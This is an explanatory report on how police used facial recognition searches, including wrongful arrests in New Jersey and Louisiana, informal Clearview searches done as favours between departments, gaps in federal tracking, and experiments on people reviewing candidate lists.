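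Sergeant Tapia, the detective on the case, wrote that he had sent the picture to two fusion centers, New Jersey's Regional Operations Intelligence Center and the New York State Intelligence Center. But the result came from Seamus Lyons, an investigator at the sheriff's department in Rockland County, New York, who had run the search. Neither affidavit explains how he got the picture. Dillon Reisman, one of the lawyers on the brief, writes in a blog post that the detective emailed it to police in Rockland County. Lyons told Tapia that he had "altered the photo on the license a little to get the pixels clear".

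The software returned one candidate, Parks, with a score of 594 on a scale up to 1,000. Lyons later testified that this was "not a very high number". A search with a cutoff can return only one candidate even when that candidate is the wrong person, but a detective could easily take a single result as a sign of certainty.

### How a "possible hit" became a "high profile comparison"

Press accounts of the case often quote the phrase "high profile comparison" as if it came from the software. CNN found the phrase in a police report, but the ACLU lawyers, who had the emails and the search result, write that it appears in neither.

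| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| Search result | One candidate, with a score of 594 |
| Lyons's email to Tapia | "Possible hit" |
| A later email from Lyons | "High number hit" |
| Tapia, speaking to another officer | "A possible lead on the person" |
| Tapia's affidavit | "A high profile comparison". "The suspect was identified as Nijeer Parks" |
| Second officer's affidavit | "A high profile comparison". "The suspect was identified as Parks" |

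"High profile comparison" looks much like a garbled version of "high number hit", so the lawyers' accusation that the officers made the phrase up seems too simple. If so, Lyons exaggerated first by calling a middling score high. Tapia then made it worse, because a judge who read "high number" might have asked what the number was, but "high profile comparison" has no meaning that anyone could check. Tapia had the 594 and could have quoted it, although he could not have judged it without knowing the software's scale.

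The word "identified" is harder to excuse. Tapia had told a colleague about a possible lead, so he knew how to describe the result accurately. He had also filled out the New Jersey center's request form, which was marked "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD, NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST". But he used that form to ask for a search, and the name came later from an investigator in another state. The lawyers quote no warning on anything Lyons sent. A request form is a poor place for the warning because the officer filling it out has no suspect yet, and so no match to doubt.

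Tapia did compare the faces. Reisman reports that Tapia emailed back "that's him" within half an hour of receiving the lead. In the affidavit, Tapia swore that he had compared the fake license with Parks's real New Jersey license and that "it is the same person". The ACLU lawyers write that the photo he used was actually an old arrest photo. Tapia had never seen the man at the hotel, so he could only judge whether Parks resembled the man in a bad photograph.

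### The second affidavit

Officer Lyszyk, who had met the man at the hotel, wrote his affidavit after Tapia's and reused some of its language but left out the face search. He wrote that Tapia had submitted the photograph through the two centers and had then heard from Lyons and from a Sergeant Dey of the Palisades Interstate Parkway police that "they had a high profile comparison". A reader would assume that officers from two departments had each looked into the matter. The brief describes only one search and does not explain what Dey contributed.

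Lyszyk's affidavit also appears to contain a third source, the hotel manager, who "advised us that Parks was the suspect". Lyszyk used Parks's name throughout, even for events before anyone had heard of him, and later admitted that the manager did not know who Parks was. Presumably the manager had pointed out a man and Lyszyk filled in the name afterward. The affidavit therefore describes a witness naming Parks on the day of the theft and two outside officers confirming it a day later, although none of the three would have had his name without the face search.

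According to CNN, an assistant prosecutor and a municipal judge approved the warrant. A judge who read both affidavits would have learned from Tapia's that face search was involved. But the two together would also have made the case look stronger, because two officers were swearing to the same identification in nearly the same words.

Lyszyk's memory of the man's face was the one piece of evidence he had that did not come entirely from the software. The police wasted it when someone told him that face search had produced a match and then showed him a single photo, of Parks. He thought it was the man. A lineup run by an officer who did not know who the suspect was would have been better, though it would have had the same weakness as the one in Dillon's case. Neither affidavit mentions that Lyszyk recognized Parks.

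The police also had evidence they could have used to test the lead without comparing faces. The man had left fingerprints on a glass door, a water bottle that probably carried his DNA, a sneaker and a receipt in his abandoned rental car. Tapia and Lyszyk applied for warrants before the laboratory results came back.

In February 2019, Parks went to the Woodbridge police station with his identification to clear up what he thought was a misunderstanding, and officers arrested him. At the time of the theft, he had been 30 miles away at a Western Union, sending money to his fiancée, and he had photographed the receipt. The New York Times' *Another Arrest, and Jail Time, Due to a Bad Facial Recognition Match* (2020) reports that he spent about $5,000 on his defense before the court dismissed the case in November 2019 for lack of evidence.

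### What Woodbridge argued

Parks sued the town's mayor, its police chief, several officers and others. The defendants asked the court to rule for them without a trial. They argued that it was reasonable to submit the photo for a search, that the software had "matched" it to Parks, and that Lyszyk's recognition of him strengthened the case for an arrest. They also told the court that the software gives "a probability of a positive match". It gives a similarity score, which the town's lawyers had apparently misread in the same way that later readers misread Dillon's 93.

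Their argument about Lyszyk is the best of these because he had seen the man in person, but it would be more persuasive if he or Tapia had told the judge so. The ACLU lawyers reply that officers who left a fact out of two affidavits were probably not relying on it. They also drafted corrected versions of both affidavits, in which Tapia receives "an investigative lead", describes the blurred picture and Lyons's alterations, says that Parks "looks similar" to the man on the license, and discloses that the fingerprint and DNA results are pending. A judge who read that version could have told Tapia to wait for the results.

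Woodbridge's police director confirmed under oath that the department had no training and no written policy on face search. ACLU's case page *Parks v. McCormac* (2024), last updated on January 29 of that year, lists the lawsuit as ongoing, with the defendants' request for summary judgment still pending.

### "A credible source" in Jefferson Parish

In June 2022, four men used a stolen credit card number to buy designer purses worth more than $12,500 from Second Act, a consignment store in Metairie, Louisiana, outside New Orleans. Two came on June 22 and two the next day, and the store's cameras recorded them. The Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office gave the case to Detective Andrew Bartholomew on July 6. On July 18 he applied for a warrant to arrest Reid, a 28-year-old transportation analyst who lived in Georgia and says he had never been to Louisiana.

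The press reports quoted the phrase accurately. In the affidavit, which Reid's lawyers quote in *Complaint for Damages* (2023), Bartholomew wrote that he "was advised by a credible source" that the heavyset man in the June 22 video was Randal Reid. He then searched for the name and found a driver's license photo that "appeared to match the description of the suspect". A judge signed the warrant that afternoon.

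An officer who writes "a credible source" normally means a person. Judges expect to learn something about how that person knows what they claim and why the police believe them, and Bartholomew explained neither. His wording also concealed that the source and the check both relied on Reid's resemblance to the man in the video. The software had chosen Reid for that resemblance, so his photo was bound to look right. A judge would have thought that someone who knew Reid had named him and that his photo had then turned out to resemble the man, which would be a real coincidence if the source was wrong.

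Bartholomew may not have run the search himself. The lawyers believe the software was Clearview, which the sheriff's office had been paying for since 2019. But the office also sent three face search requests to the state's fusion center in 2021, according to the nola.com article *JPSO used facial recognition technology to arrest a man* (2023), and the center used Clearview too. If an analyst there or a colleague in the office sent him the name, he could have had the sender in mind. The affidavit would still have been misleading, because the sender did not know Reid either.

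The phrase looks worse because Bartholomew's only source was Clearview, which tells police in its user guidelines that search results are "indicative and not definitive" and that the product is not meant as a "single-source system for establishing the identity of an individual".

In the same investigation, he swore nearly identical affidavits on July 18 and 19 against two other men, each of whom "a credible source" had named. The affidavit against one, Ashton Johnson, describes him as the heavyset man from June 22, exactly as the affidavit against Reid describes Reid. Two men had come to the store that day, and both may have been heavyset, but a judge could not have told from these descriptions which one was supposed to be Reid. The sheriff's internal summary went further and listed all three men as "positively identified". The sheriff's office later had all three warrants recalled.

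### Baton Rouge borrows the name

In the same week as the Metairie thefts, someone used a stolen card to buy a $2,800 Chanel bag at the Swap Boutique in Baton Rouge. Samuel Stafford, a Baton Rouge police detective, wrote that the men in the two cases "appear to be the same subjects". He then adopted the sheriff's identification of Reid and obtained a second arrest warrant. According to nola.com, that warrant does not state how the sheriff's office had identified him.

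Baton Rouge police could not have told the judge what methods Jefferson Parish had used. A department spokesperson said police "trusted the information" they received from the parish, and added, "What methods they used, we do not know."

Stafford may well have been right to link the two thefts, since they were similar, happened in the same week and both involved stolen card details. But the link didn't show that any of the thieves was Reid, and for that he depended entirely on Jefferson Parish. As with the two videos in Cleveland, both the link and the identification had to be right, so his case against Reid could only be weaker than Jefferson Parish's.

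The second theft also gave police a way to check whether Reid was the right man. Stafford had evidence from another shop and could check whether Reid had been there. Either department could have asked where he was that week, and phone records later placed him in Georgia.

### One search counted as two sources

On November 25, 2022, Reid was driving to a late Thanksgiving dinner with his mother when a police officer in DeKalb County, Georgia, ran his license plate. The check returned two felony warrants, one from Jefferson Parish and one from Baton Rouge. The officer compared the driver with Reid's license photo and correctly concluded that he was the man named in the warrants. A DeKalb officer then swore a fugitive affidavit based on what Jefferson Parish had sent.

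Both warrants for Reid rested on one search of one store's video, though anyone who looked him up that day would have thought that two police departments had investigated him and two judges had found probable cause. The Georgia officers had to act on either warrant, so the second probably made no difference to the arrest. But it could easily have mattered to a prosecutor or a judge deciding on bail, because a man wanted in two places looks like a more serious suspect and more likely to be guilty.

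The value of a second department's agreement depends on how that department got the name. Suppose a lead from one search has an even chance of being right, and a second department then gives the same name. The middle columns show invented figures for how often the second department would do so in each situation.

| How the second department got the name | If he is the culprit | If he is only a lookalike | Chance that the name is right |
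|---|---|---|---|
| Through its own investigation, without face search | 60% | 1% | 98% |
| By running its own face search on the same still | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| From the first department | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The second department in the bottom row would name him whether or not he was guilty, so its agreement is not further evidence against him. But the warrants would look much the same in all three rows. If Bartholomew had written "face search" instead of "a credible source", and Stafford had repeated it, a reader could at least have seen that the two cases had the same origin.

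Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, describe a Maryland case in which a woman impersonated bank customers in three counties in late 2019 and early 2020 and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent her picture to a national email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The bank investigator told police in Montgomery County that the name came from face search software. Police in the other two counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the woman as Williams, "a suspect in" the Montgomery County investigation.

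Each county after the first therefore took the earlier suspicion of Williams as a reason to suspect her too. Detectives also compared the photos and thought the two women looked alike. Williams spent six months in jail in Oklahoma and Maryland before prosecutors dropped the last charges. Nobody had told the police which person or agency ran the search, so they could not have asked how many other faces it returned.

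The law allows officers to rely on one another's information, and police work would be nearly impossible if every detective had to repeat a colleague's investigation. But the Supreme Court held in *Whiteley v. Warden* (1971) that an arrest based on another department's information is lawful only if that department had probable cause, so passing a lead along cannot add to the evidence behind it. Stafford was entitled to rely on information from Jefferson Parish, but he should have asked what that information was based on.

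### How the Louisiana case ended

Reid told the officers in Georgia that he had never been to Jefferson Parish, but they held him for extradition. His family hired a Louisiana lawyer, Tommy Calogero, who sent the sheriff's office photos and video of Reid on November 30. The office noticed a mole on Reid's face that the thief did not have. Calogero estimated that the thief was about 40 pounds heavier than Reid. A judge recalled the warrant the same day, and the jail released Reid on December 1.

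Calogero conceded that the software had made a good guess. He called Reid's face the spitting image of the thief's, which helps explain why Bartholomew was satisfied with the license photo. The difference in weight should have been easier to notice, since Bartholomew's own affidavit described the thief as heavyset.

It is less clear how Baton Rouge withdrew its warrant. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error leads to $200K* (2025) reports that the sheriff's office rescinded both warrants, but Baton Rouge had obtained its own from a different court. The complaint documents only the Jefferson Parish recall. When one department relies on another's conclusion, someone also has to tell it if that conclusion is corrected. If the second warrant had stayed in the system, it could have led to a second arrest.

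Sheriff Joseph Lopinto called Reid's detention "unfortunate by all means" and said that once his office realized the mistake, "we moved mountains in order to get him out of jail". That fairly describes the last day, but the office's defense of the months before it is weaker. Dax Russo, a deputy chief, wrote to Lopinto in January 2023 that detectives had learned when they first got face search that they needed supporting evidence before seeking a warrant. He had since met with commanders to repeat the rule. His email is good evidence that the office knew face search had led to Reid's warrant, and that its own rule should have prevented the warrant. The complaint alleges that the office had no policy on how much supporting evidence was enough, so Bartholomew could have believed that finding a similar license photo met the requirement.

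New Orleans, which borders Jefferson Parish, had written rules for face searches. Police needed a senior officer's approval to run one, other investigators had to review any possible match, and the report carried a notice that a match alone did not justify an arrest or a search warrant. Such a notice would have helped Baton Rouge police only if Jefferson Parish had forwarded the report along with the name.

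Reid sued Bartholomew and Lopinto in Georgia in September 2023, and the case later moved to federal court in New Orleans. His complaint did not name Baton Rouge's police as defendants. On May 13, 2025, he accepted $200,000 from the sheriff's office, which admitted no fault. Because of the settlement, no court will decide whether "a credible source" was a false statement.

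## Searches outside official channels: Clearview accounts and favors between departments

In the cases described so far, lawyers or reporters eventually found a document that tied the name to a face search, such as a lead report, an email or a deputy chief's reminder about the rules. Other searches leave very few records. An officer can run a photograph through an app on an account the department doesn't know about, or send it to an acquaintance in the next town who has the software. The name comes back by text message or email, and nobody writes a lead report. The public knows about these searches mostly from a leak, a federal audit and requests for police emails, so nobody can say how common they are.

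### Accounts that chiefs did not know about

Clearview AI made such searches easy. The company began in 2017 as SmartCheckr, a tool for tracking people across social media, and took its present name a year later. By 2021 it claimed to have more than 3 billion pictures, copied from Facebook, Instagram and other sites without permission. Michigan and Pinellas County run their own systems and decide who may log in, but Clearview marketed its product directly to individual officers, usually with a 30-day free trial and unlimited searches. From summer 2019 to February 2020, any officer could sign up without a supervisor's approval. In emails, the company told officers to "run wild" and to try the software on friends and family.

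In April 2021, BuzzFeed News published an investigation based on Clearview usage data from a confidential source. According to the data, more than 7,000 people at 1,803 public agencies ran almost 340,000 searches between 2018 and February 2020, or about 190 per agency. BuzzFeed News' searchable list of the agencies, *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool*, cautions that some users were only testing the software, so not all of the searches were police work. It also notes that Clearview neither verified nor disputed the data.

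The reporters contacted every agency on the list. Of those, 337 confirmed that employees had used or tested the software, 210 denied it and 1,159 did not answer the question. The denials are weak evidence, because 69 agencies first denied any use and later found that their employees had used it. Officials at 34 public bodies said they had discovered unapproved use of the software.

A police captain in Chula Vista, California, told reporters that officers "can't sign up for something like that on their own". He later found that a few had done so in 2019 and used the software to investigate threats against dozens of schools. "Absent of your inquiry, we never would have known about it," he said. In Los Angeles, more than 25 officers and investigators ran nearly 475 searches without authorization, and the department banned commercial face search in November 2020. Officers in Alameda, California,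 kept using Clearview for at least two months after the city council voted to ban the technology.

More than 40 people at the New York Police Department ran over 11,000 searches, the most of any agency in the data. The department announced new face search rules in March 2020, after a BuzzFeed News story about its use of the software. The Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office, which later obtained the first warrant for Randal Reid, ran nearly 4,200 searches. In 2021 it sent only three requests to the state's fusion center. The years differ and the larger figure may include tests, but the gap suggests that an agency's formal requests can be a poor guide to how often its officers search.

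Some officers also chose to leave the software out of their reports. In November 2019 an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a colleague in Gainesville, Florida, whether to name Clearview in reports or "keep it vague". The colleague replied that he could write "through the use of investigative techniques", though it would not be "totally wrong" to mention the program. A prosecutor reading that phrase would have no reason to ask about a candidate list. The exchange shows that leaving face search out of a report can be deliberate, but not how common this was.

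Clearview tightened its free trials after March 2020, requiring a superior's approval and an administrator who monitors use. By spring 2021 its website also stated that officers had to enter a case number before each search. Utah went further and passed a law that requires a written request for a search and bars state agencies from accepting free trials. These changes make a secret account harder to open. But a case number typed into Clearview is recorded with the company, and a detective in another department won't see it unless the officer who ran the search passes it on.

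### Federal agencies that did not track their searches

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar gap when it surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Fourteen of them had used face search systems from outside the federal government to support criminal investigations, and 13 of those 14 had no way to track which of these systems their employees used (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2021).

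One agency had to poll its field staff about their use of outside systems, and they answered from memory. Another told the auditors that its employees did not use any, then took a poll and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators said they did not track the systems because they did not own them. The Postal Inspection Service said a system's owner was responsible for governing its use. That makes some sense for passwords and security, but only the investigator's own agency can connect a search with an arrest, because the owner doesn't know what happened in the case.

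A single search can also involve both a favor and a free trial. The US Park Police told GAO that it had asked a state agency to help identify a dead person found in a park, and that the agency had run the search on a company's free trial. An auditor who asked the Park Police for a list of its software would not have learned of the search.

By March 2026, GAO considered its recommendation to track outside systems met at all but two of the 13 agencies, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. Both belong to the Justice Department, whose interim policy of December 2023 requires tracking. They told GAO that the final policy was on hold and that they had not finished their own rules. GAO had also asked each agency to assess the risks of the systems. Six had done so, three had not, and GAO dropped the request for the other four, which had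 no plans to use outside systems.

The 11 agencies don't all keep the same kind of record. The Secret Service has to log the name and owner of any partner agency's system and the date of use, and postal inspectors must also enter the case number. The FBI's directive covers the purchase, tracking and evaluation of systems, so the bureau can learn from those records what software its agents have, but a defense lawyer can't learn whether an agent searched for a particular face. GAO had asked only for this weaker kind of record, which tracks systems but not each use of them. The Capitol Police must keep a copy of the image they submit. None of these rules, as GAO describes them, requires anyone to save the candidate list.

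### Austin's officer in Leander

A police department barred from using face search can still receive results from another department. Austin's city council voted in June 2020 to bar city employees from using the technology or "information obtained" from it, unless the city manager approved an exception for an imminent danger. But police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles to the north, had access to Clearview. MacMillan (2024) reported in the *Washington Post* that Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from Leander after the ban.

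In at least six of these cases, between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed explicit requests. In at least seven others, Leander sent results, but it was unclear whether anyone had asked for them. One Leander officer, David Wilson, ran most of the searches. An Austin detective wrote to Wilson in December 2022 that Austin's robbery unit had recommended him as someone "able to do facial recognition". Austin prohibited such searches, and a spokeswoman for its police department said that neither the department nor the city had authorized any of them.

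The emails are a rare record of how officers receive such leads. When Wilson sent pictures of one man, an Austin officer wrote back, "That's him! Thank you very much". Prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. The *Post* calls the pictures an array, but they all seem to show the same man, so the officer was probably looking at several photographs of one candidate. Several photographs make a comparison easier, but a lookalike on Instagram also has many photographs, so they can make a lead look stronger than it is.

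Clearview's customers are not allowed to share their access with other agencies, but the software made it easy to export results. In 2023 Ton-That told customers that the company would restrict this feature. He warned that sharing results with people who had no training in face search "may lead to higher chances of mistakes", but he also said that too much sharing was hurting the company's business. The warning didn't cover copying pictures into an email, which Wilson seems to have done several times. An officer who copies only the picture leaves out any text around it on the results page, including the disclaimer that appeared on every page of the report in Cleveland.

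Other evidence later supported at least one of the Austin leads. Prosecutors say that a 20-year-old accused of robbing a 7-Eleven has the same hand tattoo as the man on the security video, and that he appears on social media in the same clothes. He says he is innocent and was awaiting trial when the *Post* wrote about him. A tattoo is better evidence than a second look at the face, because the software's match was not based on his hands. If police checked every informal lead like this, missing paperwork would have less effect on the accuracy of their arrests, though the defense would still need the records.

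### San Francisco's bulletins

San Francisco's ban took effect in July 2019, but the police department did not train its members on the law until September 2020. In May 2020 one officer sent photographs from two robberies and an assault to an analyst at a fusion center. In June 2021 another officer sent pictures from a stabbing to the fusion center, and six days later to the police in neighboring Daly City. None of the searches returned a match, according to the San Francisco Police Department (2023). The June 2021 requests came almost five months after all members were told in a bulletin that getting face search information from other agencies was generally unlawful.

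The number of requests is unsettled. The department's report lists four requests in three criminal incidents, but its own descriptions cover four crimes. The *Post* counted five searches, apparently because one request covered two crimes. In 2024, when a nonprofit group sued the city over its use of the technology, Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reported that police had admitted six breaches. Without the ban's requirement that the department report its use of the technology, the public might never have learned of these searches, since they did not lead police to anyone.

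Most police records preserve successful searches better than failed ones, which matters when an officer tries one agency after another. As an invented example, suppose that a search for someone who is not in the gallery produces a lookalike good enough to pass on 10 percent of the time. If an officer asks five agencies with different galleries, and the culprit is in none of them, the chance of getting at least one wrong name rises from 10 percent to about 41 percent. The agency that finds someone will probably not know that the other four didn't, and the case file may contain only the last email. Clearview's marketing emails correctly told officers that running more searches made them more likely to match a suspect, but more searches also make them more likely to match the wrong person.

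San Francisco police say they never requested the city's most disputed face search. On September 9, 2020, according to a defense lawyer, someone illegally fired a gun in the city. Police put a still from a surveillance camera in a crime bulletin and emailed it to other agencies. Staff at the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, the area's fusion center, ran the picture through their software and sent back a possible name. Police arrested a man on September 11. His lawyer, Ean Vizzi, learned about the face search when he received the prosecution's evidence, and the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported it that month. The city's Sunshine Ordinance Task Force (2022), which hears disputes over public records, included the article and the department's reply in its papers.

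The department says its own officers had recognized the man from the bulletin, and that the name the center sent merely matched theirs. Their identification counts as a second source only if they named him before they saw the mugshot the center sent. The investigators' chronological report is the document most likely to settle the order of events, but the department refused to release it.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked for 11 kinds of records about the case and the department's dealings with the center. The police first produced one, a press statement. After the group complained, the police found 20 more pages but said they could not locate any agreement with the center, although two of their officers worked there and their chief chaired its board. The task force ruled unanimously that the department had violated public records laws, EFF reports.

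In this case the center documented its result in three pages, including a cover page titled "Facial Recognition Results", the case number, and the still beside a mugshot. But an agency can also answer a bulletin with a name and no such pages. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told the *Post* he had seen evidence that police commonly used bulletins as a workaround, sending out a suspect's picture knowing that another agency might search it. A police spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Intent is hard to prove either way, because an ordinary bulletin looks the same as one sent in the hope of a face search. Mike Sena, who runs the center, said an employee there searches pictures from bulletins "quite often" when someone needs a quick response.

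Local police have also run photographs released by federal agencies through face search. When the FBI published photographs of people at the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, Miami police assigned two detectives to run them through Clearview, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021).

### A fire marshal and a protester in New York

New York police have more rules on face searches than most departments. They normally search a gallery of arrest and parole photographs, and officers need permission from senior officials to go beyond it. After a protest at Columbia University, the police system did not identify a man who had allegedly thrown an object at a student, and a detective then asked a fire marshal for help. The marshal used Clearview to search for a match to a photograph that the police had posted on Instagram, according to emails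 described in Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025).

The marshal sent back a name, along with altered images and driver's license records that police need special permission to see. According to the Legal Aid Society (2025), whose lawyers represented the defendant, a judge found that the marshal had acted in a law enforcement role, so prosecutors should have disclosed the fire department's records to the defense. The judge dismissed the case in June 2025. *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* (internetcases) explains that the prosecution had not met its disclosure duties and so was not ready for trial within the legal time limit.

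The court objected to how prosecutors had handled the search and its records, and its ruling did not depend on whether Clearview had found the right man. A student with no arrest record would not be in the police gallery, so the first search could have failed even if the second was correct. The detective's own department would have required him to ask permission for such a result, but he got it from another agency, whose files the prosecutors did not adequately pursue.

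New Orleans police relied on a private camera network that the city's limits on face search didn't cover. In 2025, shortly before the *Post* published an investigation, they said they would suspend its use, according to The Marshall Project (2025). Danny Engelberg, the city's chief public defender, objected that the safeguards meant for police and prosecutors don't bind a private group. Those safeguards could also fail to cover searches by a neighboring department that has no rules of its own.

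### Middleburg Heights and its unnamed customers

Favors can also become routine. Middleburg Heights, a Cleveland suburb of about 15,000 people, ran 1,377 Clearview searches in 2025, almost four a day and mostly for theft. Police there ran some of them for other agencies, which they would not name to News 5 Cleveland. Police chief Robert Swanson said that most departments use the regional fusion center, but that his license lets his officers help others when needed.

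The total overstates the number of cases, because officers may search several photographs, suspects or victims in one investigation. Even so, one suburb's search rate was about 70 percent of the whole county's rate through the fusion center for 158 agencies.

Unlike the officers with secret accounts, Middleburg Heights kept a log. One column lists "results", which Swanson describes as the strongest potential matches by Clearview's scoring, and another lists "additional results", which scored lower but may show some similarity. One search returned 284 leads, and the local station worried that this could put hundreds of innocent people under suspicion. There is also a risk if another department receives only one of those leads, because its detective would not know about the other 283 or which column the suspect came from.

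Middleburg Heights has the log, but a defense lawyer whose client was arrested by another department has no public list from which he could learn to ask for it.

### What does not arrive with the name

Official lead reports are far from complete. The one on Robert Williams left out details, but the Michigan State Police kept them, and his lawyers got them years later. When a name arrives by text message or in reply to a bulletin, there may be no record of such details.

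| | Official lead report | Name by text, email or bulletin reply |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate list | The searching agency may keep it even if the detective never sees it | Stays in the searcher's account, if anyone saves it |
| Second reviewer | Some agencies require one | Usually nobody checks the searcher's choice |
| Disclaimer | Often printed on the report | Missing unless the sender adds it |
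| Record of the software | The report names a face search | The message may name only the sender |

Of the four losses, the disclaimer is the easiest to replace, since a detective who knows that a name came from face search has probably heard that it is only a lead. Without a second reviewer, one person's mistake goes through unchecked, though a reviewer missed the mistake in Williams's case. Losing the candidate list matters more because it is the only way to find out later who else the software suggested.

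Losing the record that software was used is the worst of the four losses, because it conceals the other three. A bulletin asks officers whether they recognize someone. One officer might reply with a man's name because they had arrested him twice, and another because Clearview returned his picture. Both could write "that looks like" and his name. The detective should trust the first reply far more, but can't decide how much checking a reply needs without knowing where the name came from. Police in two Maryland counties received Kimberlee Williams's name in much this way. Fargo's detectives at least knew that software was involved, though not which picture West Fargo had searched.

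### The police case for asking a neighbor

Officers have reasonable answers to some of this. Software is expensive for a small department, and a detective who needs it for one case a month will not become skilled at using it. Sending the picture to somebody who runs searches every day may produce a better comparison than buying an account. The Illinois secretary of state's office, which told BuzzFeed News that it used Clearview to help other police agencies, ran nearly 8,900 searches.

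Speed is another argument. Swanson says work that used to take weeks or months can now take minutes, and that the result is only there "to give us direction". In one shoplifting case, his officers compared the search results with a state driver's photo. Police arrested the man two weeks later, after he returned to the same store in the same clothes, which supported the lead more than the photo did.

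Sena's argument is harder to dismiss. He told the *Post* that if his analysts find a possible murder suspect, "we are not going to just sit on it", and few people would want them to. A city can forbid its own officers to search, but it would be asking a lot of a neighboring agency to withhold a name that might stop a killer. In 2020 Ricky Burgess, then a Pittsburgh city councilman, argued that the city's ban would be "window dressing" because police share information with state agencies that the city doesn't control.

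None of these arguments justifies leaving out where the name came from. Sena's analysts can take a minute to add a sentence to a murder lead saying that it came from face search, how many candidates there were and which picture they used. Such a sentence is riskiest for officers whose own city has banned face search. A ban that is easy to evade may therefore make records worse by giving officers a reason to hide searches they would otherwise report. The Austin and San Francisco cases are consistent with this, but police without a ban also leave face search out of their files, so bans are at most part of the explanation.

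### Missing records and suspected errors

The loss of records is well documented. Auditors, reporters and a public records tribunal all found agencies that could not or would not say what their employees had searched. Informal searches may plausibly produce more wrong names, but nobody has tested this. GAO warned that agencies can't judge the accuracy of systems they don't know their staff use, but it did not measure any system's accuracy itself.

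BuzzFeed News reviewed a theft arrest in Forest Park, Illinois, in which Clearview had found the right woman but also matched her picture with three uninvolved people. A person with access to the app searched for computer-generated faces, which are not in any gallery, and two of the searches returned real people. Danny Tirfagnehu, a defense lawyer in the Cleveland area, says that face search in one of his cases correctly identified one person in a bar fight and misidentified another. These examples show that a careless user could easily pass on a wrong name, but official searches produce wrong names too, as they did in Detroit.

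In 2021 Ton-That cited the absence of reported wrongful arrests as evidence that his product was accurate. BuzzFeed News had found none either, though cases such as Angela Lipps's were reported later. The argument was weak even then, because someone has to trace a wrongful arrest to the software before anyone can report it as the software's mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that official and informal searches each lead to 20 wrongful arrests. If defense lawyers discover the face search in half of the official cases but in only one in 20 of the informal ones, the public will know of ten wrongful arrests from official searches and one from informal searches, and informal searches will look ten times safer.

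In Tacoma, Washington, the police department first denied using Clearview, then found that one officer had run nearly 800 searches during a yearlong free trial. A spokeswoman said the officer was not aware of any arrests that resulted from the searches.

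## Experiments on scores, lists and retold warnings

Experiments change one thing and keep the rest the same, so they can show whether officers would have written something different if the candidate list had been shorter, or if nobody had called the name a match before they looked at the faces. Case files record only what the officers did write. Most experiments on face search cover the early stages, in which someone picks a face from a list or checks a face that someone else has picked. For the later stages, in which one person tells the next what the search found, the closest experiments are on other subjects, such as the safety of an antibacterial chemical.

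### Picking a face from a list

The Australian Passport Office uses face search to catch people who apply for a passport when they already hold one under another name. Software finds the existing passport photos that most resemble the applicant's, and an officer looks through them. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people do this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. They used commercial software to find the eight faces most similar to each real application photo in a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photo of the applicant. The other half contained only lookalikes. Participants saw the eight faces in random order and had to pick out the applicant or say that none matched.

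In the main comparison, participants had 18 seconds for each list. A group of 48 students and members of the public answered correctly on 47.6 percent of lists. A group of 24 passport officers, who checked about 60 lists a day at work, got 48.1 percent right. Seven specialist examiners, who spend much of their day comparing faces in suspected fraud cases, got 69.1 percent.

Half the lists contained no match, so answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent. The ordinary officers scored no higher, although they did catch some applicants whom that strategy would always miss. Individual scores among the staff ranged from 20 to 85 percent, and years on the job made no difference to accuracy. Officers may have had little chance to learn from experience because they rarely find out when they pick the wrong face.

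The examiners missed the applicant about as often as everyone else, but they chose the wrong person less often. Avoiding wrong choices is the more important skill in a police search, because putting a stranger's name in a lead report is worse than leaving a case unsolved. But there were only seven examiners, and White and colleagues could not tell whether training, talent or feedback from coworkers had made them better. In 2018, *Improving face identification with specialist teams* used the same passport task to study which staff should do this work and how to select them.

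Citing White's work, the ACLU lawyers in the Cleveland case tell the court that human operators err on average 50 percent of the time when they review candidate lists. That rate matches the results for the students and ordinary officers, but not the examiners. It also depends on how often the right person is on the list. The researchers set that share at half, but nobody knows what it is for police searches. A fusion center's reviewer might perform more like the examiners or more like the students and ordinary officers.

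Other differences should make the task harder for police in some ways and easier in others. Stills from shop cameras are far worse than passport photos, but an analyst like Jennifer Coulson, who picked Robert Williams in Michigan, can take as long as she likes. The software was also older than today's. Newer software is more likely to put the culprit on the list, but when the culprit is not in the gallery, it probably finds closer lookalikes.

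White and colleagues saw signs of this second effect. In an earlier experiment, in which people had to find a face among ten chosen by researchers, the error rate was only 30 percent. Aging explains some of the gap between the two experiments, because the passport photos of the same adult were almost ten years apart. But aging cannot explain the errors on lists that did not include the applicant, which White and colleagues attributed to the software's ability to search more than a million faces for lookalikes. To their surprise, participants were also slightly more accurate with non-Caucasian applicants (52.3 percent) than with Caucasian ones (48.1 percent). They suggested this may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, which gave the software more Caucasian faces to choose lookalikes from. That would fit with larger galleries tending to contain closer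 lookalikes.

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, give a similar figure for professional examiners, an average error rate of around 30 percent in simulated searches. They base this on White's experiment and one that Towler and colleagues published in 2023.

Longer lists make people less accurate. In 2018, Heyer and colleagues gave lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces to government employees in Australia who worked as face examiners. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), a paper on witnesses and photo lineups, reports that the examiners working from longer lists raised more false alarms and found the right person less often. The examiners' faster judgments were also more accurate, probably because people decide quickly when a match is obvious.

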